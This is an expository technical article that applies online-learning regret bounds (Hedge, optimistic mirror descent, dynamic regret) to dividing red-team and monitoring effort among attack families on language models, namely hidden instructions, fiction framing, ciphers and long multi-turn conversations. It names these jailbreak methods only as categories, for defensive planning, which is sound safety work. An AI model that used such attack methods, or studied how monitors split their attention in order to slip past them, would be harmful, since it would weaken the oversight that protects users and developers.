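# Using forecasts of attacks to allocate red-teaming and monitoring: optimistic regret bounds against adversaries that change

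## What is being decided when red-team effort or monitoring is spread over time?

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies repeated decisions, where the result of each decision arrives before the next is due. Protecting AI systems involves many such decisions. A red team attacks a system on its developer's behalf to find weaknesses before somebody hostile does, and a monitoring team looks for attacks in the traffic of a system already in use. Neither team has time to look everywhere. An attacker may hide instructions in a document that a language model will read, present a forbidden request as fiction, write it in cipher, or spread it over many innocent-looking turns of a conversation, and time spent on one of these methods is not available for the others. Each week, each team must decide again how to divide its time, knowing slightly more than it did the week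 before.

The *defender* is whoever divides the effort, whether a red team or a monitoring team, and the K kinds of attack are *attack families*. At the start of round t, the defender picks an *allocation* p_t, a list of K shares that add up to one. Attacks arrive, some get through, and the defender takes a loss. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, gave this model its standard form, with the example of a gambler who divides a fixed stake on every horse race among friends who may or may not bet well. They assume that each option's loss in a round lies between 0 and 1, but nothing about where the losses come from. This makes the model appealing here, because hardly anyone could justify a probability distribution for next month's attacks.

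### The loss of a single round

The loss is the harm that gets past the defender. Suppose a monitoring team has four analysts, and this week's attacks would do 100 units of harm if nobody stopped them: 40 through hidden instructions, 30 through fiction, 20 through ciphers and 10 through long conversations. How much gets through depends on what an extra analyst adds. Under a *proportional* rule each analyst reads a quarter of one family's traffic, so four of them catch everything in it. Under a *halving* rule each analyst independently stops any given attack in the family with probability one half, so two analysts miss a quarter of the harm and four miss a sixteenth. (The halving rule comes from a game about assigning cyber analysts to targets in *What game are we playing?* (2018), a paper on inferring the payoffs of a game from the players' actions.)

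| Hidden instructions (40) | Fiction (30) | Ciphers (20) | Long conversations (10) | Harm missed, proportional | Harm missed, halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 analysts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 62.5 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 71.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 80 | 81.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 90 | 90.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 75 | 50 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67.5 | 45 |

In the proportional column, the even split misses 75, the average of the four rows above it. The last row is a weighted average of the same kind: half of 60, plus a quarter of 70, plus a quarter of 80. This is what it means for the loss to be linear in p_t, and it is why the four concentrated rows determine all the others. Dividing those four values by 100 gives the *loss vector* x_t = (0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9), where each entry is the loss from putting all effort on one family. The loss of any allocation is p_t·x_t, the sum of each share times its entry.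 A defender with a linear loss who knew x_t in advance would put everybody on the family with the smallest entry.

In the halving column, by contrast, the four concentrated rows average 76.6 misses, while the even split misses only 50. A loss is convex when mixing allocations does better than averaging their losses, and here the best division of the four analysts is the uneven one in the last row. Most inspection work is probably closer to convex, since the first hour on a family finds the obvious cases. Search theory, which grew out of hunting submarines in the Second World War, includes this assumption of diminishing returns. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) uses detection functions with strictly falling marginal returns, and in most of its examples, effort y in a cell finds a target hidden there with probability 1 − e^(−y). *Dual-Mandate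 Patrols* (Xu, Bondi and colleagues, 2020) describes rangers looking for snares in similar terms. The rangers divide a fixed total of hours among areas, their chance of finding something in an area never falls as the hours there rise, and they find nothing where they don't go.

Rakhlin and Sridharan (2014), in *Online Learning with Predictable Sequences*, point out that methods for linear losses also work for convex losses if x_t becomes the list of slopes of the loss at the allocation the defender has just used. A convex curve never falls below its tangent, so a regret bound for the tangent also holds for the curve. In the table's last row, a fifth analyst would save 7.5 units of harm on fiction and 5 on any other family, so the slope is steepest for fiction even though hidden instructions carry more harm. With this change, x_t depends partly on the defender's own allocation.

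### Regret, and a rule that keeps it small

The usual measure of a defender's performance is *regret*, the defender's total loss over T rounds minus the total loss of the best fixed allocation, chosen after seeing all T rounds. Total missed harm is a poor measure because a high total may only mean that there were many attacks.

R_T = Σ_t p_t·x_t − min_p Σ_t p·x_t

With linear losses, the best fixed allocation always puts all effort on a single family. Zero regret means that no fixed allocation would have let less through on the same attacks, though some harm may still have gotten through. Adding the same constant to every entry of x_t raises the team's total loss and the best fixed allocation's total loss equally, so regret does not change. A team that never learns the total harm in a week can therefore use one minus the harm in each family as its loss and get the same regret.

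The obvious rule, putting everyone on the family with the best record so far, fails badly against an attacker who knows it. If there are two families and each week's harm comes through the one the defender left alone, the defender misses all of it, but would have missed only about half by sticking to either family. Regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of weeks, T.

Freund and Schapire's answer is an algorithm called Hedge, which never commits fully:

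1. Give every family a weight of 1, and set each family's share to its weight divided by the sum of the weights.
2. When the loss vector arrives, multiply the weight of family i by e^(−η x_t(i)), where η is a positive number called the learning rate. Then go back to setting the shares.

A family's weight therefore falls exponentially with its total past loss. With K = 4 and T = 1,000, a good value of η is about 0.105. If the proportional loss vector from the table occurred every week, the shares would be 25.4%, 25.1%, 24.9% and 24.6% after one week, and 66%, 23%, 8% and 3% after 100 weeks. Because the shares barely move from week to week, an opponent can't do much to exploit them.

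The guarantee takes only a few lines to derive. The sum of the weights starts at K. After T rounds it is at least e^(−ηL), where L is the total loss of the best family, since that family's weight alone is that large. In between, each round multiplies the sum by Σ_i p_t(i) e^(−η x_t(i)), and Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for quantities between 0 and 1, caps this factor at e^(−η p_t·x_t + η²/8). Multiply the caps together, compare with e^(−ηL), take logarithms, and the result is

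R_T ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8.

The first term is the price of starting in ignorance, and a faster learning rate shrinks it. The second is the price of chasing weeks that turn out to mean nothing, and a faster rate makes it worse. They balance at η = √(8 ln K / T), which gives R_T ≤ √(T ln K / 2). For four families and 1,000 rounds each term comes to 13.2 and the bound to 26.3, or about 2.6 units of harm per week in a world with 100 units at stake. Quadruple the number of rounds and the bound only doubles, to 52.7, so the weekly excess halves to 1.3. (The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) leaves this version as an exercise; the cruder argument in its main text gives √(2T ln K), twice as much.)

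No rule can avoid the square root in the worst case. Suppose every entry of every loss vector is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1. Any defender then expects to lose 500 over 1,000 rounds, because past flips don't help predict the next one. Regret compares this loss with that of the luckiest family, and the luckiest of four families finishes roughly 16 below 500 on average. An expected regret of about 16 is therefore unavoidable, and as K and T grow, the expected regret approaches √(T ln K / 2), which is Hedge's guarantee. A defender can hope to beat the square root only if the losses have some pattern, and relying on a forecast assumes that they do.

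### What the defender sees, and who is on the other side

Hedge requires *full feedback*, meaning that the defender sees all of x_t after each round. Under *bandit feedback*, the defender learns only the loss of the family it inspected, and the shares p_t become the probabilities with which it picks that family. By the textbook's cruder analysis, the guarantee then worsens by a factor of √K, from 52.7 to 105 in the running example. Most real teams get feedback somewhere between the two. For example, rangers who split a day among three of four areas learn something about those three but nothing about the fourth.

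An *oblivious* attacker's moves do not depend on anything the defender has done, so the whole sequence of attacks could have been written down before the first round. An *adaptive* attacker's moves may depend on the defender's past choices. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) defines both formally. Someone who runs the same script against every chatbot on the internet is close to oblivious, while someone who notices which accounts get banned and changes method is adaptive. The textbook gives the example of spammers, who deliberately change what they send to beat the filter.

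Poaching offers some field evidence that attackers respond to how defenders spread their effort. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (2021) used seven years of records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, including 138,000 GPS waypoints of ranger movement. In every dataset and setting, more patrol effort in one period predicted less illegal activity in the next. *Game Theory on the Ground* (2020) also found that patrols deterred poaching, though some of it moved elsewhere. Patrol records are observational and poachers differ from prompt injectors, but people attacking software probably adapt at least as much, since they can often try again within seconds.

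Hedge's bound still formally holds when attackers react to the defender, because Freund and Schapire allow the losses to depend even on the allocation the defender has just chosen. But the comparison with the best fixed allocation becomes less meaningful, because that allocation is scored on attacks that were reactions to other allocations. A different measure, *policy regret*, tries to correct this. Attackers' reactions also complicate the loss. In the model of Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, the defender's payoff on an attacked target is linear in how well the defender covers it, as in the proportional column. But the attackers see the coverage before choosing their targets, so a small shift of effort can send them to different targets and make the defender's overall payoff jump. Chen and colleagues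 still obtain regret of order √T when the number, type and intensity of attackers vary from round to round, under both full feedback and bandit feedback, where their defender sees one aggregate result per round. They also prove that no method improves on that rate in general.

An adaptive opponent is only one reason attacks change over time. A sequence whose underlying pattern changes is *non-stationary*, which is different from being unpredictable. The coin flips above are stationary, yet nobody can predict them. Rakhlin and Sridharan mention the reverse case of data that moves in phases, where the loss vector from k rounds ago is a good guess at the next one. If four attack families rotate weekly, each causing all the harm in its week, a defender can predict the next family by looking back four weeks. Under the proportional rule, every fixed allocation here misses three quarters of the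 harm, so a defender with zero regret does too.

### Monitoring and red-teaming are not the same problem

In monitoring, the people attacking the system produce the sequence of loss vectors. They have aims and may be watching the defender, and some would change their behaviour because the defender had predicted it.

In red-teaming the sequence consists of the tested system's weaknesses. The entry for a family is low when testing there would expose a great deal, and the loss is the harm from weaknesses still undiscovered when the round ends. These numbers move because developers patch a hole, add a filter or release a new model. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) found that past success rates are a good guide to which attacks to try first, and that they go stale when the tested system's defences change. *RedTWIZ* (2025), which describes a red team's entry in a competition,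 starts from more ignorance than that: its authors had a limited number of interactions, did not know where each system was weak, and so treated the choice of attack strategy as a bandit problem. (They call the teams under test "defenders". Here the red team is the defender, since it is the one dividing the effort.)

The sequence a red team faces is not oblivious in the formal sense, because developers fix what the team finds, and an attack family the team has tested heavily tends to yield less afterward. But the developers are not trying to make the team's forecasts fail. A red team may also know things about the next round that no monitoring team could know about its attackers, such as which patch ships on Thursday. Full feedback is easier for a red team to get, too. With enough money, it can run every attack family against a copy of the system and observe all of x_t, whereas a monitoring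 team can do so only by going back over traffic it had skipped to stay within budget.

In either version the defender may have a *forecast* M_t, a guess at the next loss vector that is available before it chooses p_t. Hong's search problem shows how much a forecast can help or hurt. Suppose a searcher has two units of effort to divide between two cells, and putting y units in the target's cell finds it with probability 1 − e^(−y). A searcher who is 80% confident that the target is in the first cell maximizes its expected chance of success by putting 1.69 units there and 0.31 in the second. It expects to find the target 71% of the time, but the actual chance is 82% if the target is in the first cell and 26% if it is in the second. Splitting the effort evenly would give 63% in both cases, so acting on the belief finds more targets only if targets of this kind are in the first cell more than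 two-thirds of the time.

Hong's target stays in one place and has no information about the searcher. An attacker who could guess the searcher's belief would always pick the second cell. A forecast of attacks is useful only if the actual attacks resemble it, and the attacker may have good reason to make sure they don't. Optimistic online learning addresses whether a defender can gain from a forecast when it is right without losing too much when it is wrong, including when someone has deliberately made it wrong.

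## How does an optimistic algorithm use a forecast, and what does it guarantee?

An optimistic algorithm adds a forecast of the coming week's losses to the record of past losses and sets the allocation from the combined record. When the real losses arrive, it replaces the forecast with them. Rakhlin and Sridharan generalized this idea and proved that the defender's regret then depends on how wrong the forecasts were, and that the number of rounds affects regret only through those errors.

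### Hedge with one more week in the record

For Hedge the change is small:

1. Keep a weight for each family, starting at 1.
2. Take the forecast M_t, multiply family i's weight by e^(−η M_t(i)), and set the shares p_t in proportion to the results.
3. When x_t arrives, return to the weights from before step 2, multiply them by e^(−η x_t(i)) instead, and go back to step 2.

As a formula, p_t(i) is proportional to exp(−η[x_1(i) + … + x_{t−1}(i) + M_t(i)]).

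Suppose η is 0.263 and the loss vector was (0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9) in each of the first ten weeks, for hidden instructions, fiction, ciphers and long conversations in that order. The record alone would give shares of 35.5%, 27.3%, 21.0% and 16.1%. Then somebody publishes a tool for writing requests in cipher. The team now expects ciphers to account for 60 of the 100 units of harm in week 11, hidden instructions for 20, and the other two families for 10 each. Under the proportional rule the forecast is (0.8, 0.9, 0.4, 0.9), and the shares become 35.1%, 26.3%, 23.1% and 15.5%. Ciphers actually account for 50 units that week and hidden instructions for 30. Before week 12, the team adds the actual loss vector, (0.7, 0.9, 0.5, 0.9), to the record and discards the forecast.

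A change of two percentage points is small for an expected tripling of cipher attacks, because one forecast with entries between 0 and 1 can change the ratio between two families' shares by a factor of at most e^η, which here is 1.3. Much of a forecast's value is indirect, since good forecasts let a defender use a higher learning rate and so respond faster to everything, including the forecasts.

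The simplest forecast is that next week will look like this one. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2013) point out in *Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences* that, with this forecast, Optimistic Hedge becomes ordinary Hedge with the latest loss vector counted twice.

### The two general forms

A team may want something other than Hedge, or may have rules of its own, such as a minimum of 5% of its time for every family. Two more general algorithms cover such cases. *Optimistic follow-the-regularised-leader* picks, from the allocations the rules allow, the one that minimises

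η p·(x_1 + … + x_{t−1} + M_t) + ψ(p).

The function ψ is the regulariser, a penalty that grows as the allocation becomes more lopsided. Without it, the algorithm would assign everybody to the family with the best record, counting the forecast as part of that record.

*Optimistic mirror descent* keeps two allocations. One of them, q_t, reflects only losses that have really occurred. The defender uses the other, p_t:

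- p_t minimises η p·M_t + B(p, q_t)
- q_{t+1} minimises η q·x_t + B(q, q_t)

B is the Bregman divergence defined by ψ, which measures how far apart two allocations are. Each step balances a lower loss against a smaller change in allocation. The defender uses the forecast to move from q_t to p_t for one week only, and the next step starts again from q_t.

If ψ(p) is the negative entropy, the sum of p_i ln p_i over the families, and the only constraint is that the shares sum to one, both algorithms reduce to optimistic Hedge. With a 5% floor, their allocations can differ because mirror descent applies the floor to its running record every week, while follow-the-regularised-leader applies it only to the final choice.

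### Where the forecast enters the proof

Let e_t be the forecast's largest error on any family in round t. The forecast error D_T is the sum of e_t² over all rounds. (The largest single gap is the distance that goes with Hedge. Other regularisers go with other distances.)

The derivation for plain Hedge followed the sum of the weights, and it still works here. Each round multiplies the sum by Σ_i q_t(i) e^(−η x_t(i)), where q_t is the allocation based on the record alone. But the defender now uses p_t, so the factor has to be rewritten in terms of p_t:

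Σ_i q_t(i) e^(−η x_t(i)) = Z_t × Σ_i p_t(i) e^(−η(x_t(i) − M_t(i))), where Z_t = Σ_i q_t(i) e^(−η M_t(i)).

Because the exponential function is convex, Z_t is at most e^(−η p_t·M_t). The other part contains the losses only as errors, x_t − M_t, and these lie between −e_t and e_t. Hoeffding's lemma, which allows for the width of that range, caps this part at e^(−η p_t·(x_t − M_t) + η² e_t²/2). Multiply the two caps and the forecast cancels, leaving

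e^(−η p_t·x_t + η² e_t²/2).

Plain Hedge had η²/8 where this has η² e_t²/2, and that is the only difference. The rest of the argument goes through as before and gives

R_T ≤ (ln K)/η + (η/2) D_T.

Rakhlin and Sridharan's bound for optimistic mirror descent has the same shape:

R_T ≤ R²/η + (η/2) D_T,

where R² (no relation to the regret R_T) is the gap between the largest and smallest values of the regulariser. For the entropy it is ln K. Their proof works for any regulariser that curves enough, and it starts from an identity. For any fixed allocation p*,

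(p_t − p*)·x_t = (p_t − q_{t+1})·(x_t − M_t) + (p_t − q_{t+1})·M_t + (q_{t+1} − p*)·x_t.

Over all the rounds, the last two terms add up to at most R²/η, minus an amount for each move the allocation made, because the algorithm chose p_t to do well against M_t and q_{t+1} to do well against x_t. The remaining term multiplies the forecast error by the distance between the allocation the defender used and the one it moved to after seeing x_t. That distance is roughly η times the error, so the product grows with the square of the error, and the amount subtracted for moving cancels part of it. This leaves (η/2)e_t² per round. The analysis in *Adaptivity and Universality* (2025) still uses a decomposition of this kind.

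The best learning rate is η = √(2 ln K / D_T), and the bound becomes √(2 D_T ln K). For four families and 1,000 rounds:

| Largest error each week | D_T | Best η | Bound on regret | Excess harm per week, of 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.053 | 52.7 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 0.105 | 26.3 | 2.6 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 0.263 | 10.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.527 | 5.3 | 0.5 |

The bound is proportional to the typical forecast error. As that error goes to zero, the learning rate can grow without limit and the bound also goes to zero. This agrees with a standard result that Abernethy, Lai and colleagues (2018) use in *Faster Rates for Convex-Concave Games*: a player who knows the next loss vector, adds it to the past losses and puts everything on the option with the lowest total never has positive regret. Iosifidis, Mhaisen and Leith (2025), in *Optimistic Learning for Communication Networks*,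 describe optimistic learning as an interpolation between this hypothetical player and an ordinary cautious algorithm.

### What a bad forecast costs

When losses and forecasts both lie between 0 and 1, each error is at most 1, so D_T is at most T. The bound is therefore 52.7 at worst, twice the 26.3 for plain Hedge. Rakhlin and Sridharan give the same factor of two.

The second row of the table shows where the two comes from. Plain Hedge is optimistic Hedge with a forecast of 0.5 for every family every week. This forecast multiplies every weight by the same number, so it doesn't change the shares. It is never off by more than 0.5, while other forecasts can be off by as much as 1. Judged by these guarantees alone, a forecast is worth having if the root mean square of its largest error each week is below 0.5, which is not a demanding standard.

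The standard is even lower than it looks. Adding the same constant to every entry of M_t changes no shares either, so an error common to all the families costs nothing. A team that underestimates the harm through every family by 10 units has, for this purpose, a perfect forecast. It needs to know which families will be worse than which, and by how much, but it does not need to know how busy the week will be. (Chen, Luo and Wei (2021), in *Impossible Tuning Made Possible*, exploit the same fact to derive several older bounds from their own.)

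All this assumes that the learning rate suits the actual forecast errors. Suppose the team expects errors of 0.2, fixes η at 0.263, and then gets forecasts that are as wrong as possible every week. The first term of the bound is 5.3 and the second is 131.6, for a total of 137. With η fixed, the second term also grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the bound no longer guarantees, as Hedge's does, that average regret shrinks toward zero. The defender can limit the regret from wrong forecasts only by noticing the errors and lowering η.

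### Which forecast to use

The theorem places no conditions on M_t except that it exists before the defender chooses p_t. Rakhlin and Sridharan list several candidates:

- *The last round*, M_t = x_{t−1}. D_T then adds up the squared changes from each round to the next, and the result is a path-length bound.
- *The running average* of all past loss vectors. This gives a variance bound, since D_T is then close to the total squared deviation from the long-run mean.
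- *Fading memory*, a weighted average in which the weights can favour recent rounds, or a fitted autoregressive model.
- *The same phase of the last cycle*, M_t = x_{t−k}, or an average over all earlier occurrences of the phase.

The last two have no special names. Their bounds are the general one with that forecast substituted.

Which forecast does best depends on how the attacks change. The table gives the forecast error D_T from week 5 onward for three artificial histories, each with four attack families and 1,000 weeks. The first is the weekly rotation described earlier. In the second, one family accounts for all the loss for 250 weeks, then the next takes over. In the third, every family's loss is 0.4 or 0.6 each week, decided by a coin flip, and the table gives the average over the flips.

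| History | Last round | Running average | Four weeks ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly rotation | 996 | 564 | 0 |
| Long regimes | 3 | 480 | 12 |
| Noise around a fixed level | 37 | 11 | 37 |

Each forecast wins once. The last round is nearly perfect for long regimes and as bad as possible for the rotation. The running average wins under noise because copying last week also copies last week's luck. (Its 564 in the top row looks worse than it is. After a few cycles the running average is almost the same number for every family, so it does about what plain Hedge does.)

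A team can also use *outside intelligence*, such as a threat report, a patch schedule, chatter on a forum, or a language model's guess at next month's attacks. Rakhlin and Sridharan explicitly allow an external source to supply the forecast M_t. Iosifidis and colleagues complain that researchers seldom ask who that source would be. Their example is a cache, a store of files kept close to users, whose operator must guess which films people will request. The operator can use the streaming service's recommendations as the forecast, although nobody knows beforehand how many users will follow them. Similarly, a threat report may contain information that the record of past attacks lacks, but the team learns how reliable the resulting forecast is only by using it.

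When returns diminish, the losses are convex and x_t is the list of slopes at the allocation the defender is about to choose. Forecasting x_t then means forecasting the defender's own decision as well as the attacks, a complication that Iosifidis and colleagues also raise. Under the halving rule, even if the defender knows that ciphers will carry 60 units, the saving from an extra analyst on ciphers depends on how many are already assigned to them. One easy solution is to compute the slopes at a guess of the allocation, such as last week's. The only harm from a bad guess is a larger D_T. Lekeufack and Jordan (2024), in *An Optimistic Algorithm for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, instead let the forecast give a slope for every possible allocation, and assume that these slopes change smoothly from one allocation to the next.

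Lekeufack and Jordan's main result concerns limits that the defender learns about only after acting. For example, a monitoring team might have to keep the delay to legitimate users below some level without knowing in advance how much delay an allocation will cause. The algorithm takes a forecast of the losses and another of the limit. Its regret is of the order of the square root of the loss forecast's error, and its total violation of the limit is of the order of the square root of the limit forecast's error, up to a logarithmic factor. If both forecasts are useless, both quantities are roughly the usual √T.

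### Setting the learning rate without knowing D_T

The best η depends on D_T, which nobody knows until the end. The oldest remedy is the *doubling trick*. The defender starts with a high η and keeps a running total of the squared errors. Once the second term of the bound exceeds the first, the defender halves η and resets the total. Rakhlin and Sridharan prove that the resulting bound is at most 8 times the bound for the ideal η. Applying that factor raises the bound from 10.5 to 84, which is far worse than ignoring the forecast. The factor is surely loose (they describe one step in their calculation as a "gross over-bound"), but this method gives no useful guarantee at 1,000 rounds.

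A smoother method lowers η a little each week, in inverse proportion to the square root of the errors so far. Rakhlin and Sridharan show in their paper on games that mirror descent with such a rate has regret of at most 3.5 R_max(√D_T + 1), where R_max² is the largest Bregman divergence between any two allocations. For the entropy this divergence is infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing. A family whose share has fallen almost to zero can take arbitrarily long to recover. They fix this by mixing in a tiny equal share for every family each week, which adds a factor to the bound that grows with the logarithm of T.

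Follow-the-regularised-leader avoids the problem, because its analysis measures the best allocation only against the starting point, where the gap is ln K. *Accelerating Optimization via Adaptive Prediction* (2015) works this out for Hedge with the last round as forecast. The regulariser grows with the accumulated error, there is no learning rate to choose, and the bound holds at whatever round the defender stops:

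R_T ≤ 2√(2 ln K · (C + Σ_t ‖x_t − x_{t−1}‖²)),

where C is a cap on the size of the losses, here 1. With four families and changes of at most 0.2 a week, this comes to about 21 after 1,000 rounds. That is twice the ideal 10.5, but still below plain Hedge's 26.3. If the losses swing by 1 every week it comes to 105, or four times plain Hedge.

When the forecast fails, an optimistic algorithm's regret bound still grows at the same rate as an ordinary algorithm's, but its constant is usually larger, as Iosifidis and colleagues note. The common claim that optimism does no harm in this case is therefore true only of the growth rate. The larger constant hardly matters with thousands of rounds and good forecasts. But a red team that plans monthly has perhaps 50 rounds before the system it tests has changed substantially, and a factor of two or four may decide whether it should use an optimistic algorithm.

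### Several forecasters at once

A team will often have several forecasts and no idea which to trust. Rakhlin and Sridharan's solution is to run a second copy of Hedge on the forecasters themselves. After every round the algorithm multiplies each forecaster's weight by e raised to minus its squared error, and the forecast M_t for the next round is the weighted average of what the forecasters predict. Optimistic mirror descent then uses M_t as if it came from a single source. With N forecasters, the best of which has total error D*, the guarantee is

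R_T ≤ R²/η + 3.2 η (D* + ln N).

The bound depends on the number of forecasters only through its logarithm. For four families and 1,000 rounds, if the best of five forecasters is never off by more than 0.1, the bound with the best η is about 14. With fifty forecasters it would be about 16. But the constant in the bound has risen from 0.5 to 3.2. If the best of the five is off by 0.2 each week, the bound is 27, marginally worse than plain Hedge without forecasts. Consulting many sources therefore improves on plain Hedge's guarantee only if at least one of them is really good.

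The algorithm scores forecasters by how well they predict the loss vector, not by how much harm they help to stop. A forecaster that is accurate about three unimportant families but vague about the one that matters could still earn a high weight. Iosifidis and colleagues describe an alternative in which each forecaster gets its own optimistic algorithm, another algorithm ignores forecasts, and a top-level algorithm learns how to mix the allocations they all propose.

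Forecasts may also cost money. Rakhlin and Sridharan consider an investor who can buy only one forecast per round and so never sees how the others would have done. Their bound for this case contains a term 32N³ ln(TN). With N = 5 vendors and T = 1,000 rounds, this term raises the regret bound to about 435, out of a maximum possible loss of 1,000. A team that buys threat intelligence should therefore obtain every vendor's past forecasts and score them all, if the contracts allow it.

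### From variation bounds to "impossible tuning"

In 2007, before the term "optimistic" was in use, Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz asked whether an algorithm's regret could depend on how much the losses vary instead of on the number of rounds. Hazan and Kale (2010), in *Extracting Certainty from Uncertainty*, proved that it could, even when an adversary picks the losses. Their bounds depend on deviations from the long-run average, so they are small when the losses stay near one level. The algorithm in *Online Optimization with Gradual Variations* (Chiang and colleagues, 2012) already made two updates per round, and its bounds depend instead on the change between consecutive rounds, which can be small even when the losses eventually move far from where they started.

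Rakhlin and Sridharan saw that the proofs don't rely on any special property of the average or the last round, so an arbitrary forecast M_t can replace either. This was the decisive step for a security team, because the forecast could then use information from outside the record of past rounds.

One remaining weakness was that D_T counts the largest error in each round, on whichever family it occurs. A forecaster who is very accurate on hidden instructions and very inaccurate on ciphers has a large D_T, even if the effort should have gone to hidden instructions. Steinhardt and Liang (2014), in *Adaptivity and Optimism*, obtained bounds that depend only on the variance or path length of the best option, resolving an open problem that Kale had posed in 2012. But their learning rate had to suit that option's errors. Each family needs a different rate, and the defender does not know which family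 will be best until the end. So many attempts to get all the bounds at once had failed that researchers called the problem the "impossible tuning" issue.

Chen, Luo and Wei solved it, up to a factor involving ln T. Their algorithm is a version of optimistic mirror descent with three changes. Every family has its own learning rate, which falls as the forecast's errors on that family accumulate. No share may fall below 1/(KT). And before updating the record, the algorithm adds to each family's loss a correction of 32 times its learning rate times its squared forecast error, so a family the forecaster keeps getting wrong looks slightly worse than it was. The regret against family i is then at most of the order of

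ln(KT) + √(ln(KT) · Σ_t (x_t(i) − M_t(i))²),

for every i simultaneously, with nothing to tune. With linear losses the best fixed allocation puts everything on one family, so the forecast has to be accurate only about that family.

This suits security, where a team usually has good intelligence about only some attacks. It may know one criminal group's methods in detail and nothing about those of other groups. By choosing M_t appropriately, the defender can also limit its regret against one chosen option to the order of ln(KT), while keeping its regret against all the others to roughly √T. If that option is the team's existing way of dividing its effort, the team can try the new algorithm knowing that it will do at most slightly worse than if it had changed nothing, judged on the same attacks.

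The constants in this bound are also large. The theorem caps every learning rate at 1/64, so for four families the start-up term alone is about 64 ln 4, or 89. Plain Hedge's entire bound stays below that for the first 11,000 rounds. The algorithm may well do better in practice than the theorem guarantees. The theorem is evidence that partial knowledge can be enough, but at the scale of weekly decisions it gives no reason to prefer this algorithm over a simpler one.

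### What the guarantee leaves out

Every bound so far assumes full feedback. The defender needs it to update the weights, and now also to compute the forecast's error and adjust the learning rate. A monitoring team that reads only part of its traffic can do none of this. Versions for bandit feedback exist, but their guarantees are weaker, and Chen, Luo and Wei show that their own result has no counterpart in that setting.

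The bounds also compare the algorithm with a fixed allocation, judged on the losses that occurred. As with plain Hedge, they do not cover the attacks that a different allocation would have provoked.

A fixed allocation can be a poor standard even when the attackers don't react. In the weekly rotation, every fixed allocation misses 75% of the harm. Optimistic Hedge, using the loss vector from four weeks ago as its forecast, still misses about 48%, however high its learning rate. The forecast counts as one week of evidence, which is enough to bring the coming family level with those that have already had their turn in the current cycle, but not ahead of them. Over the four weeks of a cycle, the right family therefore gets all of the effort, then a half, a third and a quarter. The regret is well below zero, so the guarantee holds easily. A defender who put all of the effort on the predicted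 family would have missed nothing, but would have had no protection if the rotation had stopped.

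## What if the best allocation itself keeps changing?

Suppose hidden instructions cause all the harm for 500 weeks, then attackers switch entirely to ciphers for another 500. With four families and the learning rate of 0.105 that suits 1,000 weeks, Hedge needs the whole second half to offset what it learned in the first, so the defender misses the equivalent of 494 of the 500 weeks of cipher attacks. Yet its regret is about 7, far below the guaranteed maximum of 26.3, because every fixed allocation also misses at least half the harm. In the weekly rotation, the best fixed allocation misses three quarters of the harm, so a defender can have low regret and still miss about that much.

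### Dynamic regret

*Dynamic regret* compares the defender with a sequence of allocations u_1, …, u_T that may change from round to round:

R_T(u_1, …, u_T) = Σ_t p_t·x_t − Σ_t u_t·x_t.

In the strictest version of dynamic regret, u_t is the best allocation for round t alone. Hedge's dynamic regret in the example is then 507, and a defender with zero ordinary regret in the rotation has a dynamic regret of 750.

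No algorithm can keep dynamic regret small against every sequence of harms. If each week's harm comes through one of the four families, drawn uniformly at random, any defender will on average miss 750 weeks' worth of harm out of 1,000, while the best sequence of allocations, picked afterwards, misses none. Dynamic regret therefore grows in proportion to T in the worst case, and a useful bound has to include some measure of how much changes. Jadbabaie, Rakhlin and colleagues (2015), in *Online Optimization*, proved a bound that combines three such measures.

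### Three measures of change

The first is the forecast error D_T. The second, C_T, measures how much the best allocation moves, by summing the distances between each round's best allocation and the previous one. Moving all effort from one family to another adds 2 to C_T, since one share falls by 1 and another rises by 1. The third, V_T, measures how much the losses move. It sums, over rounds, the largest change in any allocation's loss since the previous round. For linear losses, this is the largest change in any entry of x_t.

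C_T can be large when V_T is small, and vice versa, as Jadbabaie and colleagues show with two examples. In the first, two options take turns being better, each time by 1/T. Over 1,000 weeks the best allocation switches every week, so C_T is about 2,000, while V_T is about 1. A defender who never switched would incur half a week's extra harm in total. In the second example, the loss vector alternates between (−½, 0) and (0, ½). The first option is always better by ½, so the best allocation never changes, but V_T is about 500. Both losses rise and fall together, so V_T includes changes between busy and quiet weeks that don't affect the decision.

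The table gives all three measures for four histories, using the best of the simple forecasts. That forecast is 0.5 for every family until there is an earlier value to copy.

| History over 1,000 weeks | C_T | V_T | D_T |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sudden switch, halfway | 2 | 1 | 1.25 (last round) |
| Steady drift from one family to another | 2 | 1 | 0.25 (last round) |
| Weekly rotation | 1,998 | 999 | 1 (four weeks ago) |
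| A random family each week | about 1,500 | about 750 | 250 (0.5 throughout) |

The random attacks show less movement than the rotation on both C_T and V_T. But no forecast of the random attacks can have an expected error below 250, whereas the rotation is perfectly predictable after a month. Only D_T reflects this difference, because it depends on how well the attacks were forecast.

### A bound with all three

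Up to constants and a factor of log T, Jadbabaie and colleagues prove that dynamic regret against the best allocation of each round is at most

√(D_T + 1) + min{ √((D_T + 1) C_T), ((D_T + 1) T V_T)^(1/3) }.

The first term bounds the regret against a fixed allocation, as in the ordinary optimistic bound. The second term, which is the smaller of two quantities, bounds the extra regret when the comparison allocation changes over time.

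The version with C_T comes from a change in the proof for mirror descent. When the comparison is with a fixed allocation, the terms that measure its distance from the running record cancel from one round to the next. If the comparison allocation moves, the cancellation leaves a remainder proportional to the size of the move divided by the learning rate. A higher learning rate shrinks this remainder but increases the regret due to forecast errors, and the best balance between the two gives a total of order √(D_T C_T).

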